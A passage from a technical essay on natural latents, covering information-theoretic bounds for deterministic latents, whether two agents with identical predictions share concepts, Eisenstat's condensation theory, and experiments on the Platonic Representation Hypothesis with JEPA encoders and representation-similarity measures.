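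w·I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)

over functions Γ with the smallest value of

w·I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)

over all latents. The published theorem is the case w = 1. For any other fixed weight, a bound follows at once with a larger factor, C·w if w is above 1 and C/w if it is below. The interesting possibility is a single factor that works for all weights.

The nearly fair coin also rules this out for large weights. At k = 0.45 and w = 14,000, the constant and the copy each have a weighted error of about 1 bit, while the coin's identity has an error of only 0.0143. In this family the ratio grows in proportion to √w. These examples don't rule out a single factor for all weights up to 1, where redundancy counts at least as much as mediation.

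### More than two observations

The contributor who wanted the fixed-mediation version later extended the theorem to any number of observations, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and published a Lean proof. The errors are again KL divergences added together. For n observations, the mediation error becomes

Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ|Λ),

the amount by which the observations still depend on one another given Λ. With two observations this is the same as I(X;Y|Λ).

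A latent has weak redundancy if we can still recover it after deleting any one observation, and strong redundancy if we can recover it from any single observation. The two conditions are the same for two observations, but strong redundancy requires much more when there are many. For example, if we treat each of 1,000 coin flips as a separate observation, any 999 of them nearly determine whether the coin favours heads, but a single flip gives little information about it. This latent therefore has weak redundancy but not strong redundancy. If each observation is instead a run of 1,000 flips, it has both.

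The first version of the proof covered only weak redundancy, although its author had intended to cover strong redundancy. The kernel can't detect this kind of mismatch between statement and intention, and the author didn't notice it until someone asked about the errors. The current version covers both kinds, along with the intermediate conditions in which one may delete a given number of observations.

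The bound in the extended theorem depends on the number of observations. Someone with a thousand observations therefore can't rely on the factor of 7.

### Finding the function

For a finite table, the theorem implies that Γ can be found by trying every function and keeping the best. This is impractical for all but very small tables, because the number of ways to group the cells grows from 15 for a two-by-two table to about 10 billion for a four-by-four table and about 5 × 10¹⁸ for a five-by-five table.

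Lorell still wanted a constructive proof, one that describes how to get from the distribution, or from a good stochastic latent, to a deterministic latent within the guaranteed error. The clustering methods produce a latent but don't guarantee that its error is within that bound.

Lorell also hoped for a shorter proof, and several readers wanted a nearly exact constant for the same reason. A proof whose constant is hundreds of times too large can rely on crude estimates that have little to do with why the theorem is true. A proof of the exact constant would have to account for the worst distributions, and these would show which kinds of shared information a deterministic latent captures least well.

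## Two agents with different latents

Wentworth and Lorell's original purpose was to compare two agents who make the same predictions. For that, it is enough to know that a deterministic latent exists, even without a practical way to find it.

Suppose Alice and Bob always make the same forecasts about the mirror and the skin. Alice thinks in terms of the room's temperature, while Bob has no such concept and just remembers how the mirror looked. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of case famous. The question is when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable contains hers, without knowing what Bob's variable is.

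### The assumptions

In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume three things:

- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every pair (x, y), though they may disagree about anything else in the world.
- They divide what they observe into X and Y in the same way.
- Each agent's latent mediates between X and Y. The independence only has to hold in that agent's own model.

Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might have if and only if X and Y each determine it on their own. Since Alice's latent is already a mediator, meeting this condition makes it a deterministic natural latent.

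### The proof

Let Γ be Alice's latent and Λ be Bob's. The approximate version of the "if" half takes three lines:

1. H(Γ|Λ) = I(Γ;X|Λ) + H(Γ|X,Λ) ≤ I(Γ;X|Λ) + H(Γ|X).
2. I(Γ;X|Λ) ≤ I(Γ,Y;X|Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Γ;X|Y,Λ).
3. I(Γ;X|Y,Λ) ≤ H(Γ|Y,Λ) ≤ H(Γ|Y).

Putting them together gives

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y).

If X and Y each determine Γ, then Γ is part of what they share. Bob's latent accounts for everything X and Y share, so it must contain Γ.

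Wentworth and Lorell prove the same result with diagrams. They start with arrows from Λ to X and from Λ to Y, then attach one copy of Γ to X and another to Y. This adds H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y) to the approximation error. The two copies are now connected only through Λ, so Λ must determine Γ.

This theorem gives the 0.058-bit limit for the median of 1,000 flips, where H(Γ|Y) is the only nonzero term on the right-hand side.

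The bound does not depend on Alice's mediation error, so even if her latent is only redundant, like the first bit of the label in Harwood's set of coins, it can be approximately recovered from Bob's. One reader of the paper suggested applying this to cases where a human's concept is redundant and an AI's internal variables mediate. The human could then, in principle, recover the concept from the AI's variables without seeing the observations.

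### Why the conditions are necessary

The "only if" half follows from two simple choices Bob could make. He may use Λ = X, because a copy of X mediates perfectly between X and Y, and Alice's guarantee then requires X to determine Γ. He may also use Λ = Y, so Y has to determine Γ too.

The temperature fails this test. If Bob remembers only the mirror, his latent leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about whether the room is cold, even though he predicts the skin exactly as well as Alice does.

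The converse also holds approximately. If every exact mediator leaves at most η bits of uncertainty about Γ, then H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y) are each at most η. In the other direction, if both entropies are at most η, then every exact mediator leaves at most 2η bits of uncertainty about Γ. So the conditions are necessary and sufficient up to a factor of 2.

We have to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because the guarantee doesn't imply it. For example, a constant is a function of any latent Bob could have, but it explains nothing.

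The guarantee also runs in only one direction. Bob's copy of the mirror might be a photograph with millions of pixels, almost none of which Alice could reconstruct from Γ. The guarantee concerns information rather than computation, so Γ may be very hard to compute from Bob's latent even when that latent determines it completely.

### Minimality, maximality and near-uniqueness

If Γ is a good deterministic latent, the inequality has two consequences, depending on which side Γ is on.

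With Γ as the redundant variable, every other mediator nearly determines it. Γ is then the smallest mediator, in the sense that all the others contain it. With Γ as the mediator and any redundant variable Γ′ in the other position,

H(Γ′|Γ) ≤ I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ′|X) + H(Γ′|Y),

so Γ nearly determines everything that one can read off from either observation. It is the largest redundant variable.

*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* takes these properties as definitions. Any two minimal mediators nearly determine each other, since each is a mediator and is nearly a function of every mediator. A largest exactly redundant variable always exists, namely the block label, though it may be just a constant, as in the bathroom. But an exactly minimal mediator exists only when an exact natural latent does, because it has to be a function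 of both copies.

Now suppose Γ and Γ′ are both good deterministic latents. Writing the inequality once in each direction and adding, we get

H(Γ|Γ′) + H(Γ′|Γ) ≤ (total error of Γ) + (total error of Γ′).

This bound can't be improved in general. For the two-flip coin at k = 0.0584, a copy of one flip and a constant each have a total error of 0.5 bits. The copy has one bit of entropy given the constant, and the constant has none given the copy, so the left side is exactly 1 bit. These are the two best deterministic latents for that coin, and they share no information. Near-uniqueness is meaningful only when the errors are small compared with the entropy of the latents.

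Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties give minds a reason to converge. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should favor the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with losing some inputs should favor variables it can recover from the rest. This seems plausible as an intuition about efficient systems, but the theorem proves only that Bob's latent contains Γ, not that Bob keeps Γ as a separate variable.

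### When the latents are random

An earlier version of the paper used stochastic latents and gave a weaker guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical models with the latent "cold or warm", but each resolves an ambiguous morning with a private coin flip. They then disagree on 5.2% of mornings, and Bob's value leaves 0.297 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Of those 0.297 bits, 0.120 are Alice's private randomness and tell us nothing about the mirror or the skin. What the stochastic theorem limits is the rest. If the two latents are independent given (X,Y), then

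I(Λ_Alice;X,Y|Λ_Bob) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ_Bob) + I(Λ_Alice;X|Y) + I(Λ_Alice;Y|X).

The proof has the same steps as before, with mutual information in place of entropy. Here the left side is 0.177 bits and the right side is 0.333 bits. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* states that, in the exact case, one can compute Alice's latent from Bob's and some noise independent of everything else.

The 2026 theorem lets us replace this with a guarantee about a definite function. Let Alice's latent have a stochastic total error of ε, and let Bob's have a mediation error of δ. The theorem supplies a function Γ of (X,Y) whose deterministic total error is at most Cε, and the translation inequality then gives

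H(Γ|Λ_Bob) ≤ δ + Cε.

This is an unpublished derivation from the two theorems. For example, suppose X and Y share 5 bits, ε is 0.05 bits and δ is 0.1 bits. With C = 7, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.45 bits of uncertainty about Γ, so Bob's best guess at Γ is wrong at most 22.5% of the time.

A constant Γ would satisfy that bound too, so we also need to know that Γ isn't trivial. Its entropy is at least I(X;Y) minus its own mediation error. Subtracting H(Γ|Λ_Bob) from this gives

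I(Γ;Λ_Bob) ≥ I(X;Y) − δ − Cε,

which is 4.55 bits in the example. Nearly all of what X and Y share is in a variable that Bob can nearly compute. Alice can nearly compute it too, by the same inequality with her own mediation error in place of Bob's.

Γ can differ from the latent Alice started with. If Alice's latent was the thermometer's sixteen readings, Γ does not need to include the 3 bits of detail. Γ can also lose information about the observations. For the two-flip coin at k = 0.10, the best stochastic latent carries 0.33 bits about the flips, while the best function is a constant and carries none. The stochastic inequality limits how much of Alice's information about the observations Γ can lose to at most (C + 1)ε bits, which is 0.4 bits in the numerical example.

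### How closely the agents must agree

Alice and Bob will rarely have exactly the same probabilities. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that a small disagreement in predictions can cause a large disagreement in latents if we measure disagreement by KL divergence.

X is the million-bit input to a communication channel, and Y is its million-bit output. Y is a copy of X if the channel works and independent of X if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns that probability to it working.

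The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny for strings of this length. For Alice, X itself, which contains a million bits, is an excellent latent, with a total error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the constant is just as good, though it contains no bits.

Making the strings longer and the doubt smaller can make the errors arbitrarily small while the gap between the latents grows exponentially in the divergence, so no theorem of the desired form can hold.

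Fifty bits is a small amount of evidence here. If Bob compares the first 60 positions of the two strings and they all match, his odds move to about 1,000 to 1 in favor of a working channel, and he adopts Alice's latent. Several commenters thought such a sudden change was reasonable. One gave the example of neuroscientists, who can come to divide up the brain differently after a short paper reports a decisive experiment. Another commenter doubted that realistic agents, with somewhat different training data, would ever differ in the way Alice and Bob do.

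That doubt looks right to me only for agents whose probabilities are close in a stricter sense.

Alice and Bob are almost as far apart in total variation distance as two agents can be, because each expects what the other considers nearly impossible. When the distance is small, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's continuity bound limits how much Γ's errors can change between agents. For four-valued observations and a distance of one in a thousand, the sum of Γ's two redundancy errors grows by at most 0.05 bits. For million-bit strings, keeping the growth to 0.02 bits requires a distance of at most about one in a hundred million.

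Wentworth and Lorell consider several repairs. One is to replace KL divergence with another measure, which they are reluctant to do because they want to connect the theory with thermodynamics. Another is to assume one true distribution and have both agents look for latents of that distribution.

They also try the latent that comes from resampling each string given the other. Alice's and Bob's versions still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what each value implies about the strings. A month later they proved a general bound of this kind, which they call mediocre because it grows with the number of observations.

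*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* instead adds the requirement that a latent stay good when the weights of a mixture change. Such a latent is also good for each distribution in the mixture. Redness is the intended kind of example, since it should work for both red cars and red ink. In the channel example, neither agent's latent meets this requirement.

### Choosing X and Y

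The best latent also depends on the choice of what counts as X and what counts as Y. For example, the two strings that share their first 1,000 bits and have 1,000 private bits each could be regrouped so that one observation contains both copies of the shared bits and the other contains all the private bits. These new observations are independent, so the best latent is a constant, even though the bits and their probabilities haven't changed.

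Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised this dependence on the choice of variables in a 2023 critique of Wentworth's wider programme. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favors one division into variables, because causes act locally and nobody's senses combine distant patches of space. One of the three critics answered that physicists often describe a group of particles by its center of mass and the distances from it, which is a sensible description even though it mixes all the particles' positions.

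Locality rules out my regrouping of the strings if each string sits in its own place. It doesn't determine how large the patches should be or where each one ends, and the errors depend on both.

### Concepts that the observations do not settle

People often care about things they can observe only unreliably. In the example of the owls and finches, each birdwatcher judges the sex correctly 75% of the time, and a breeder may care about the sex far more than the kind. But a latent that records only the kind has a mediation error of just 0.046 bits. Bob can therefore predict almost perfectly with this latent, even though it leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the sex.

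Better observations would help, since two watchers who each held the bird would both know its sex. If no two available observations each nearly determine a concept, Alice cannot conclude from the theorem that Bob has it.

### How common good latents are

Slight noise destroys an exact latent, as the stray probability in the four-by-four table did, but often leaves a good approximate one. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, Y copies a fair bit X, except that 1% of the time Y is an independent fair bit instead. Using a copy of X as the latent still gives a total error of only 0.045 bits.

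Approximation doesn't rescue weaker relationships. Two normally distributed measurements with a correlation of 0.5 share 0.21 bits. By the formulas in *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, any latent that explains all of this has redundancy errors averaging at least 0.29 bits per side, more than the measurements share in the first place. That post also extends the identity behind Wyner's common information to latents with a mediation error:

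I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = [I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y)] + I(X;Y|Λ).

The sum of the redundancy errors therefore equals the information the latent carries beyond the shared information, plus the dependence between the observations that it leaves unexplained. A pair of observations has a good latent only if both terms can be small at once.

Wentworth and Lorell's paper gives informal examples of where to expect this. Besides the gas and the die, it describes a process with a slow part and a fast part. After enough steps, the fast part no longer depends on its starting point, while the slow part has almost certainly not changed, so the slow part is a good latent between the start and the end. Nobody has shown what share of everyday concepts resembles these examples.

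Nate Soares made a related point in a 2023 review. Soares had pursued the same goal at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and liked Wentworth's intuitions, but thought the technical results were oversold. One central theorem worked only for infinitely many variables, while the world contains finitely many objects. Another assumed that a short summary of the observations exists, which Soares thought was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap, and later admitted underestimating how hard the finite case would be.

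The complaint about infinity no longer applies to the translation inequality or the 2026 theorem, which both hold for finite distributions with explicit errors. The complaint about summaries still applies, because both theorems assume a good latent and neither explains why one should exist in the world. Soares guessed that there are a great many natural abstractions, and that which of them a mind uses depends on its architecture, training and goals.

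Chan, Lang and Jenner made two other criticisms relevant to Alice and Bob: the theory didn't cover how a mind encodes its abstractions, and few experiments supported it. Wentworth agreed with the point about encoding. The translation theorem still has this limitation, since it implies that Bob's latent contains Γ but doesn't specify where.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but minds have many concepts, each about some things and not others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, compares whole sets of latents. Abram Demski, who reviewed the theory in *Condensation*, notes that its goals and methods resemble those of natural latents.

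Each latent in the set has a scope, the group of observations it is about. You must be able to reconstruct each observation from the latents whose scopes include it. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski compares the scopes to a library's card catalogue, where you look up which books to fetch for a question. The score for a question is the number of bits you have to fetch, and it can't be lower than the entropy of the observations you asked about.

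*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic. The table gives the bits needed for different questions.

| Question about | Entropy | Raw words only | Topic filed under all three | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
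| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only filing the topic under all three words reaches the minimum for every question. The other arrangements fetch the topic more than once.

For two observations, condensation and deterministic natural latents measure the same thing. If we file Γ under both X and Y, file X and Y under themselves, and count only the information each adds to Γ, then answering a question about X takes H(Γ) + H(X|Γ) bits, which exceeds H(X) by H(Γ|X). The excess is H(Γ|Y) for a question about Y and I(X;Y|Γ) for a question about both. These three excesses are exactly the three deterministic errors.

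The theories give different results when there are more observations. Suppose words 2 and 3 also share a bit S that word 1 lacks, such as whether they are in capitals. The topic T is the only thing that every word reveals, so it is the best candidate for a natural latent of all three. But T doesn't explain S. A condensation assigns S to words 2 and 3 and still has a perfect score.

### What each theory guarantees

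If two agents both have perfect scores, then for any scope, the latents filed at that scope or larger ones carry the same information for both agents. The individual latents needn't match. For example, Alice might file S under words 2 and 3, while Bob's entry for those words records whether S equals the topic T. Bob's entry alone gives no information about S, but together with T it determines S.

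Real scores are never perfect, and *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes what still holds when they are not. In one example, there are many dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. If every die contributes to enough observations, its bias can be recovered from a large part of them. If the scopes in both agents' sets also differ enough from one another, each of Alice's latents has one counterpart among Bob's.

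Without that separation, Alice's and Bob's latents agree more loosely. Each might summarize a random walk by recording its position at certain times, then at times in between, and so on. If they choose different times, none of their latents match, but a few of Bob's nearly determine each of Alice's. Eisenstat expects a similar problem with pictures, where the shape of a tree and the shape of a branch overlap, and lists finding better examples as an open problem.

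Condensation can match up many concepts at once, including ones that concern only some of the observations, which a single natural latent can't do. But the translation theorem for natural latents requires much less of Bob. If Bob stores only raw words, Bob's set scores badly and condensation's agreement theorem doesn't apply. The translation theorem still guarantees that Bob's latent contains the topic, because a copy of word 1 mediates between words 1 and 2.

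Both theories assume shared observations. Demski points out that both try to derive agreement on abstract concepts from agreement on a few given variables. Kirchner had difficulty choosing those variables. Treating word positions as the observations worked for the openings of children's stories, where "once upon a time" always occupies the same places, but revealed nothing shared in random passages from the web.

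Eisenstat's theory doesn't include a method for finding a good set of latents either. Kirchner used the score to compare existing methods for extracting features from language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which describes each input with a few active features, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the stories.

The autoencoder scored worse than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The autoencoder used each feature for a single word, while principal component analysis split the 50 words into broad groups and so conveyed more with the same number of features. The score can therefore distinguish better representations from worse ones, but Kirchner didn't test whether two representations with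 good scores contain the same concepts.

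## Neural networks trained on different views of the same world

Alice and Bob are idealized, but researchers can train real neural networks separately and compare what they learn. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues reported that vision models and language models represent the same items more similarly as the models grow. They conjectured that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

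Balestriero and LeCun made the main attempt to prove the conjecture in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026). The closest earlier proof they know of, by Ziyin and Chuang (2025), covers only deep linear networks.

### What a JEPA learns

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has an encoder that turns each input into a vector of k numbers, called its embedding. It learns from positive pairs, which are inputs that someone has declared to be views of the same thing. One part of the training loss is the squared distance between the two embeddings in a pair. Giving every input the same embedding would minimize this part alone, just as the constant latent has no redundancy error. A second part of the loss prevents this collapse. In the version the proof covers, each of the k numbers must have mean 0 and variance 1 and be uncorrelated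 with the others, a requirement known as whitening.

Balestriero and LeCun define good views as two observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two people's captions. Bad views are two altered copies of a single observation, such as two crops of one photograph or two copies of one caption with different words masked. The crops share a camera angle, and the masked captions share the writer's choice of words. An encoder can use these shared details to make the embeddings of the two views agree. But a caption doesn't reveal the camera angle, so an encoder trained on captions can't match image embeddings that depend on it.

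Next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models, has the form of a JEPA with bad views. The two views are the beginning of a document and the token that follows, and they are bad because they share an author and a style as well as a subject.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem is about a world with finitely many states. Each modality, such as images or text, turns a state z into an observation, and different states always give different observations. A positive pair joins states z and z′ with probability π(z,z′). Suppose also that

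- all modalities have the same π;
- training reaches the exact minimum of the loss over the whole distribution;
- this minimum is unique up to rotation.

Then the encoders of any two modalities give every state the same embedding, up to a single rotation. (Rotations here include reflections.)

The proof uses the fact that each observation determines its state, so one can rewrite every encoder as a function of the state. All the modalities then have the same loss over the same set of functions, and therefore the same minimizers.

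Most of the difficulty is in the uniqueness assumption. For whitened embeddings, it depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix

K(z,z′) = π(z,z′) / √(p(z) p(z′)),

where p(z) is the probability of state z. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the constant function. The best embedding uses the next k eigenvectors, and it is unique up to rotation if the eigenvalue μₖ is strictly larger than μₖ₊₁. Each eigenvalue is the correlation between a feature's values at the two ends of a pair. If the mirror and the skin in the bathroom were a positive pair, μ₁ would be 0.81, which is also their maximal correlation.

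When the pair has an exact natural latent, the table of π splits into blocks, with z and z′ independent inside each one. K then has one eigenvalue of 1 per block, and its other eigenvalues are 0. If k is one less than the number of blocks, the embedding is the block label written as a vector.

If two modalities have different positive pairs, the distance between their embeddings after the best rotation is at most a multiple of the mismatch between their matrices, divided by the gap μₖ − μₖ₊₁. When the gap is small, a small mismatch can therefore cause a large disagreement between the embeddings.

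### The same conditions in bits

Suppose two views show exactly the same scene, each view determines the scene, and their other details are independent. Then the scene is an exact deterministic latent, so any variable that mediates between the views must contain all the information in the scene.

The JEPA theorem does not apply when both views in each pair come from the same state, unless the embedding is large enough to represent every function of the scene. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that every pair then joins a state to itself, so K is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1. Every whitened function of the scene has zero prediction loss, so there is no unique minimum. With 60 states and embeddings of 8 numbers, the minimizers form a 436-dimensional set, and rotations account for only 28 of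 those dimensions.

Li's smallest case has three scenes and an embedding of one number. If the scenes are equally likely, one encoder could assign them the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, while another assigns 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both have zero loss. Their values are uncorrelated, so by the rotation measure they are as far apart as two encoders can be. But the first encoder's value identifies the scene, so it determines the second's value exactly and, measured in bits, contains all of its information.

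The JEPA loss rewards agreement between views, which is a form of redundancy. It doesn't require mediation, because the embedding doesn't have to account for everything the views share. Any function of a redundant variable is also redundant, so the eigenvalue gap, rather than redundancy, has to determine which functions to keep.

Li doesn't claim the theorem is false. The theorem's formal version allows a pair to come from different but related states, so a gap can exist, although the paper's introduction describes the pairs as two observations of one scene. Real captions also leave out much of a photograph, which breaks the assumption that every observation determines its state. Some features are then preserved better than others from one caption to the next, so a gap can exist within each modality, but the best-preserved features may differ between captions and photographs.

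The two theories also measure error differently. Relabeling a variable's values doesn't change its entropy or mutual information. Sameness up to rotation is much stricter, because a rotation preserves distances and angles. If an embedding's real-valued coordinates can vary continuously, its deterministic redundancy errors are usually infinite, as they were for a coin's exact bias. Applying the 2026 theorem on natural latents would therefore require rounding the embeddings first.

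Unlike the translation theorem for Alice and Bob, the JEPA theorem describes how the encoders store what they share. If its assumptions hold, k matched pairs of observations whose embeddings point in k independent directions are enough to find the rotation.

### From 145,000 captions to 940 million images

Balestriero and LeCun's smaller experiments used 29,000 photographs from Flickr with five captions each. They trained an image encoder on only the photographs and three text encoders on only the captions. The text encoders had nearly the same architecture, but one was trained with good views, one with bad views and one with next-token prediction.

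The score for each pair of encoders is the percentage of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both embedding spaces. With 1,000 test items, the score expected by chance is 1%. The score was 6.2% with good views, 4.7% with bad views and 4.2% with next-token prediction.

The larger experiments used the texts that accompany 940 million web images, but not the images. For 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, the table gives the fraction of neighbours that each text model shared with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text.

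| Text model | Parameters | Training | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 21.6 million samples | 10.9% |
| Next-token prediction | 109 million | 900 million samples | 11.1% |
| JEPA, bad views | 109 million | 900 million samples | 8.8% |
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 900 million samples | 18.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 15–18 trillion tokens | 15.1% |
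| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 15–18 trillion tokens | 15.4% |

The claim that good views need 42 times fewer training samples comes from the first two rows. A good-view sample contains three texts, so the saving in tokens is 14-fold. The saving could be smaller still, because Balestriero and LeCun didn't score the next-token model earlier in its training. Li adds that the comparison mixes the effect of the views with that of repeated data. In a fairer comparison, between 33-million-parameter encoders after 21.6 million samples each, good views scored 10.8% and next-token prediction 7.1%.

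The advantage over the 72-billion-parameter model depends on where the texts came from. An image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each image, and its vision component had learned from matched images and text. When Balestriero and LeCun used only the original web text and a paraphrase of it, the score fell from 10.7% to 6.0%. The source of the texts doesn't affect the comparisons between training methods, which used identical texts.

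They also tested the proposed mechanism by estimating how much of each Flickr text embedding depends on the scene and how much on the wording of the caption. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scene's share was 0.80 with good views, 0.66 with bad views and 0.61 with next-token prediction. The three ranked the same way on error against DINOv2 after the best rotation, with errors of 33.5, 39.4 and 40.3 out of a possible 64. These correspond to average correlations of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.37 per dimension, so even the good-view encoder was far from matching DINOv2.

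A test with video clips supports the idea that models trained on similar pairs of views learn similar representations. DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views. It agreed more with an image encoder trained on crops of the same frame (14.4%) than with one trained on different frames of a clip (13.2%).

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments exactly meets the theorem's assumptions. The results are good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, but they don't confirm that encoders become identical up to rotation.

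### Swapping a state between language models

Two models can have similar representations without either being able to use the other's. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model could use another's hidden state, the vector a model computes at a given word and layer. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the first model answers "Berlin". They took the second model's hidden state at the word "France", rotated and scaled it, and put it in place of the first model's hidden state at "Germany". If the first model can use this vector, it answers "Paris", which it has to retrieve from its own weights.

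The experiment covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. For each pair, one rotation and one scale factor were fitted on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models got right, then tested on other subjects. The median success rate was 41%. Replacing the state at "Germany" with the first model's own state for "France" worked only 55% of the time, so the rotation achieved about three quarters of the success rate possible with the model's own states. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

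A rotation that used only 256 dimensions of each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can stretch some directions more than others, did significantly better than the rotation for one pair of models and significantly worse for eleven. Balestriero and LeCun found something similar when they connected an image encoder to a text decoder to caption images. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation on the Flickr photographs it was fitted to, but about a fifth worse on photographs from another collection.

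The JEPA theorem doesn't explain why a rotation works so well between language models. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction determines a model's context vectors at best up to an invertible linear map, which could stretch them in any way. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, also found that separately trained small transformers differ by an apparently random rotation. I suspect rotations work partly because the models have similar architectures and training methods.

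The swap also tests only a small part of the state. The rotated vector has to identify the country for the answer to change to "Paris", but the two models could differ in everything else they represent about France.

### Weaker similarity under better controls

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. First, greater width can inflate CKA, a common similarity measure that is supposed to be near 0 for unrelated representations. With 1,024 items, comparing random vectors of 768 numbers with random vectors of 384 numbers would give a CKA of about 0.34. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

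To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the representations no longer corresponded, repeated the comparison and used the result as the baseline. Most of the convergence in global measures then disappeared. The networks' representations still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend also largely disappeared when measured by the distance left between representations after the best rotation, which is the kind of agreement the JEPA theorem is about. Balestriero and LeCun's main scores count neighbours, so width can't account for them.

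Agreement about neighbours also has a weakness as a measure, because it can depend on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images and captions, but 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of models from the same modality kept their agreement as the collection grew, so the larger number of items alone doesn't explain the drop.

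Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse categories but not a common representation. This contradicts the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis but roughly fits what the theory of natural latents would predict. A car's pose is rarely in its caption, so a variable that can be inferred from either the photograph or the caption alone would not include the pose.

Agreement on coarse structure can still be enough to match two embedding spaces. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates between text models without matched examples. Balestriero and LeCun similarly aligned images and captions using only the shapes of the two sets of points. On 40,504 test pairs, the true match was closer than about 98.2% of the alternatives, leaving about 700 wrong matches that were closer.

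### Shared data as a rival explanation

Networks might agree because their training data comes from the same people. People choose what to photograph, usually objects of a size they handle or notice, and captions mention what people find worth mentioning. Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same web text. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributed convergence to shared training data, scale and objectives.

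Balestriero and LeCun's results show that shared data can't be the whole explanation, because different training methods gave quite different scores on identical texts. But the good views also depended on people deciding which captions belonged together. Natural latents depend on the choice of X and Y in the same way.

The translation theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations. Training on similar data is one way to make this approximately true, so shared data is not an objection to the theorem. But it means the experiments provide little evidence about a mind with different senses or a different history. A better test would use networks trained on recordings that nobody had selected or described, perhaps at scales that people can't see.

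### Mediation and redundancy inside networks

Nobody appears to have published measurements of both mediation and redundancy errors inside trained networks. The closest result is in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022), which estimates how much the hidden states of trained agents reveal about nearby obstacles. Each half of the state carried about 0.7 nats of this information, and the whole state carried 0.8, so one half added about 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) to the other. This is a redundancy error if the two halves are the observations and the obstacles are the latent. The mediation error would be the information that the halves share about everything else, which the study didn't measure. The estimates are lower bounds from a neural network, so a difference as small as 0.1 nats is uncertain.

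Balestriero and LeCun's Flickr experiment allows another rough estimate. After the best rotation, the image and text embeddings had a correlation of 0.70 along the text encoder's main direction, falling to about 0.1 by the sixtieth direction. If the two values along the main direction are normally distributed, they share 0.49 bits. By the earlier formulas for normally distributed measurements, a latent that explained all of this shared information would have redundancy errors totalling at least 0.77 bits, whereas the constant latent's total error would be only 0.49 bits. The encoders had many weakly related features in common, but even their main shared direction was too noisy to be a good natural latent.
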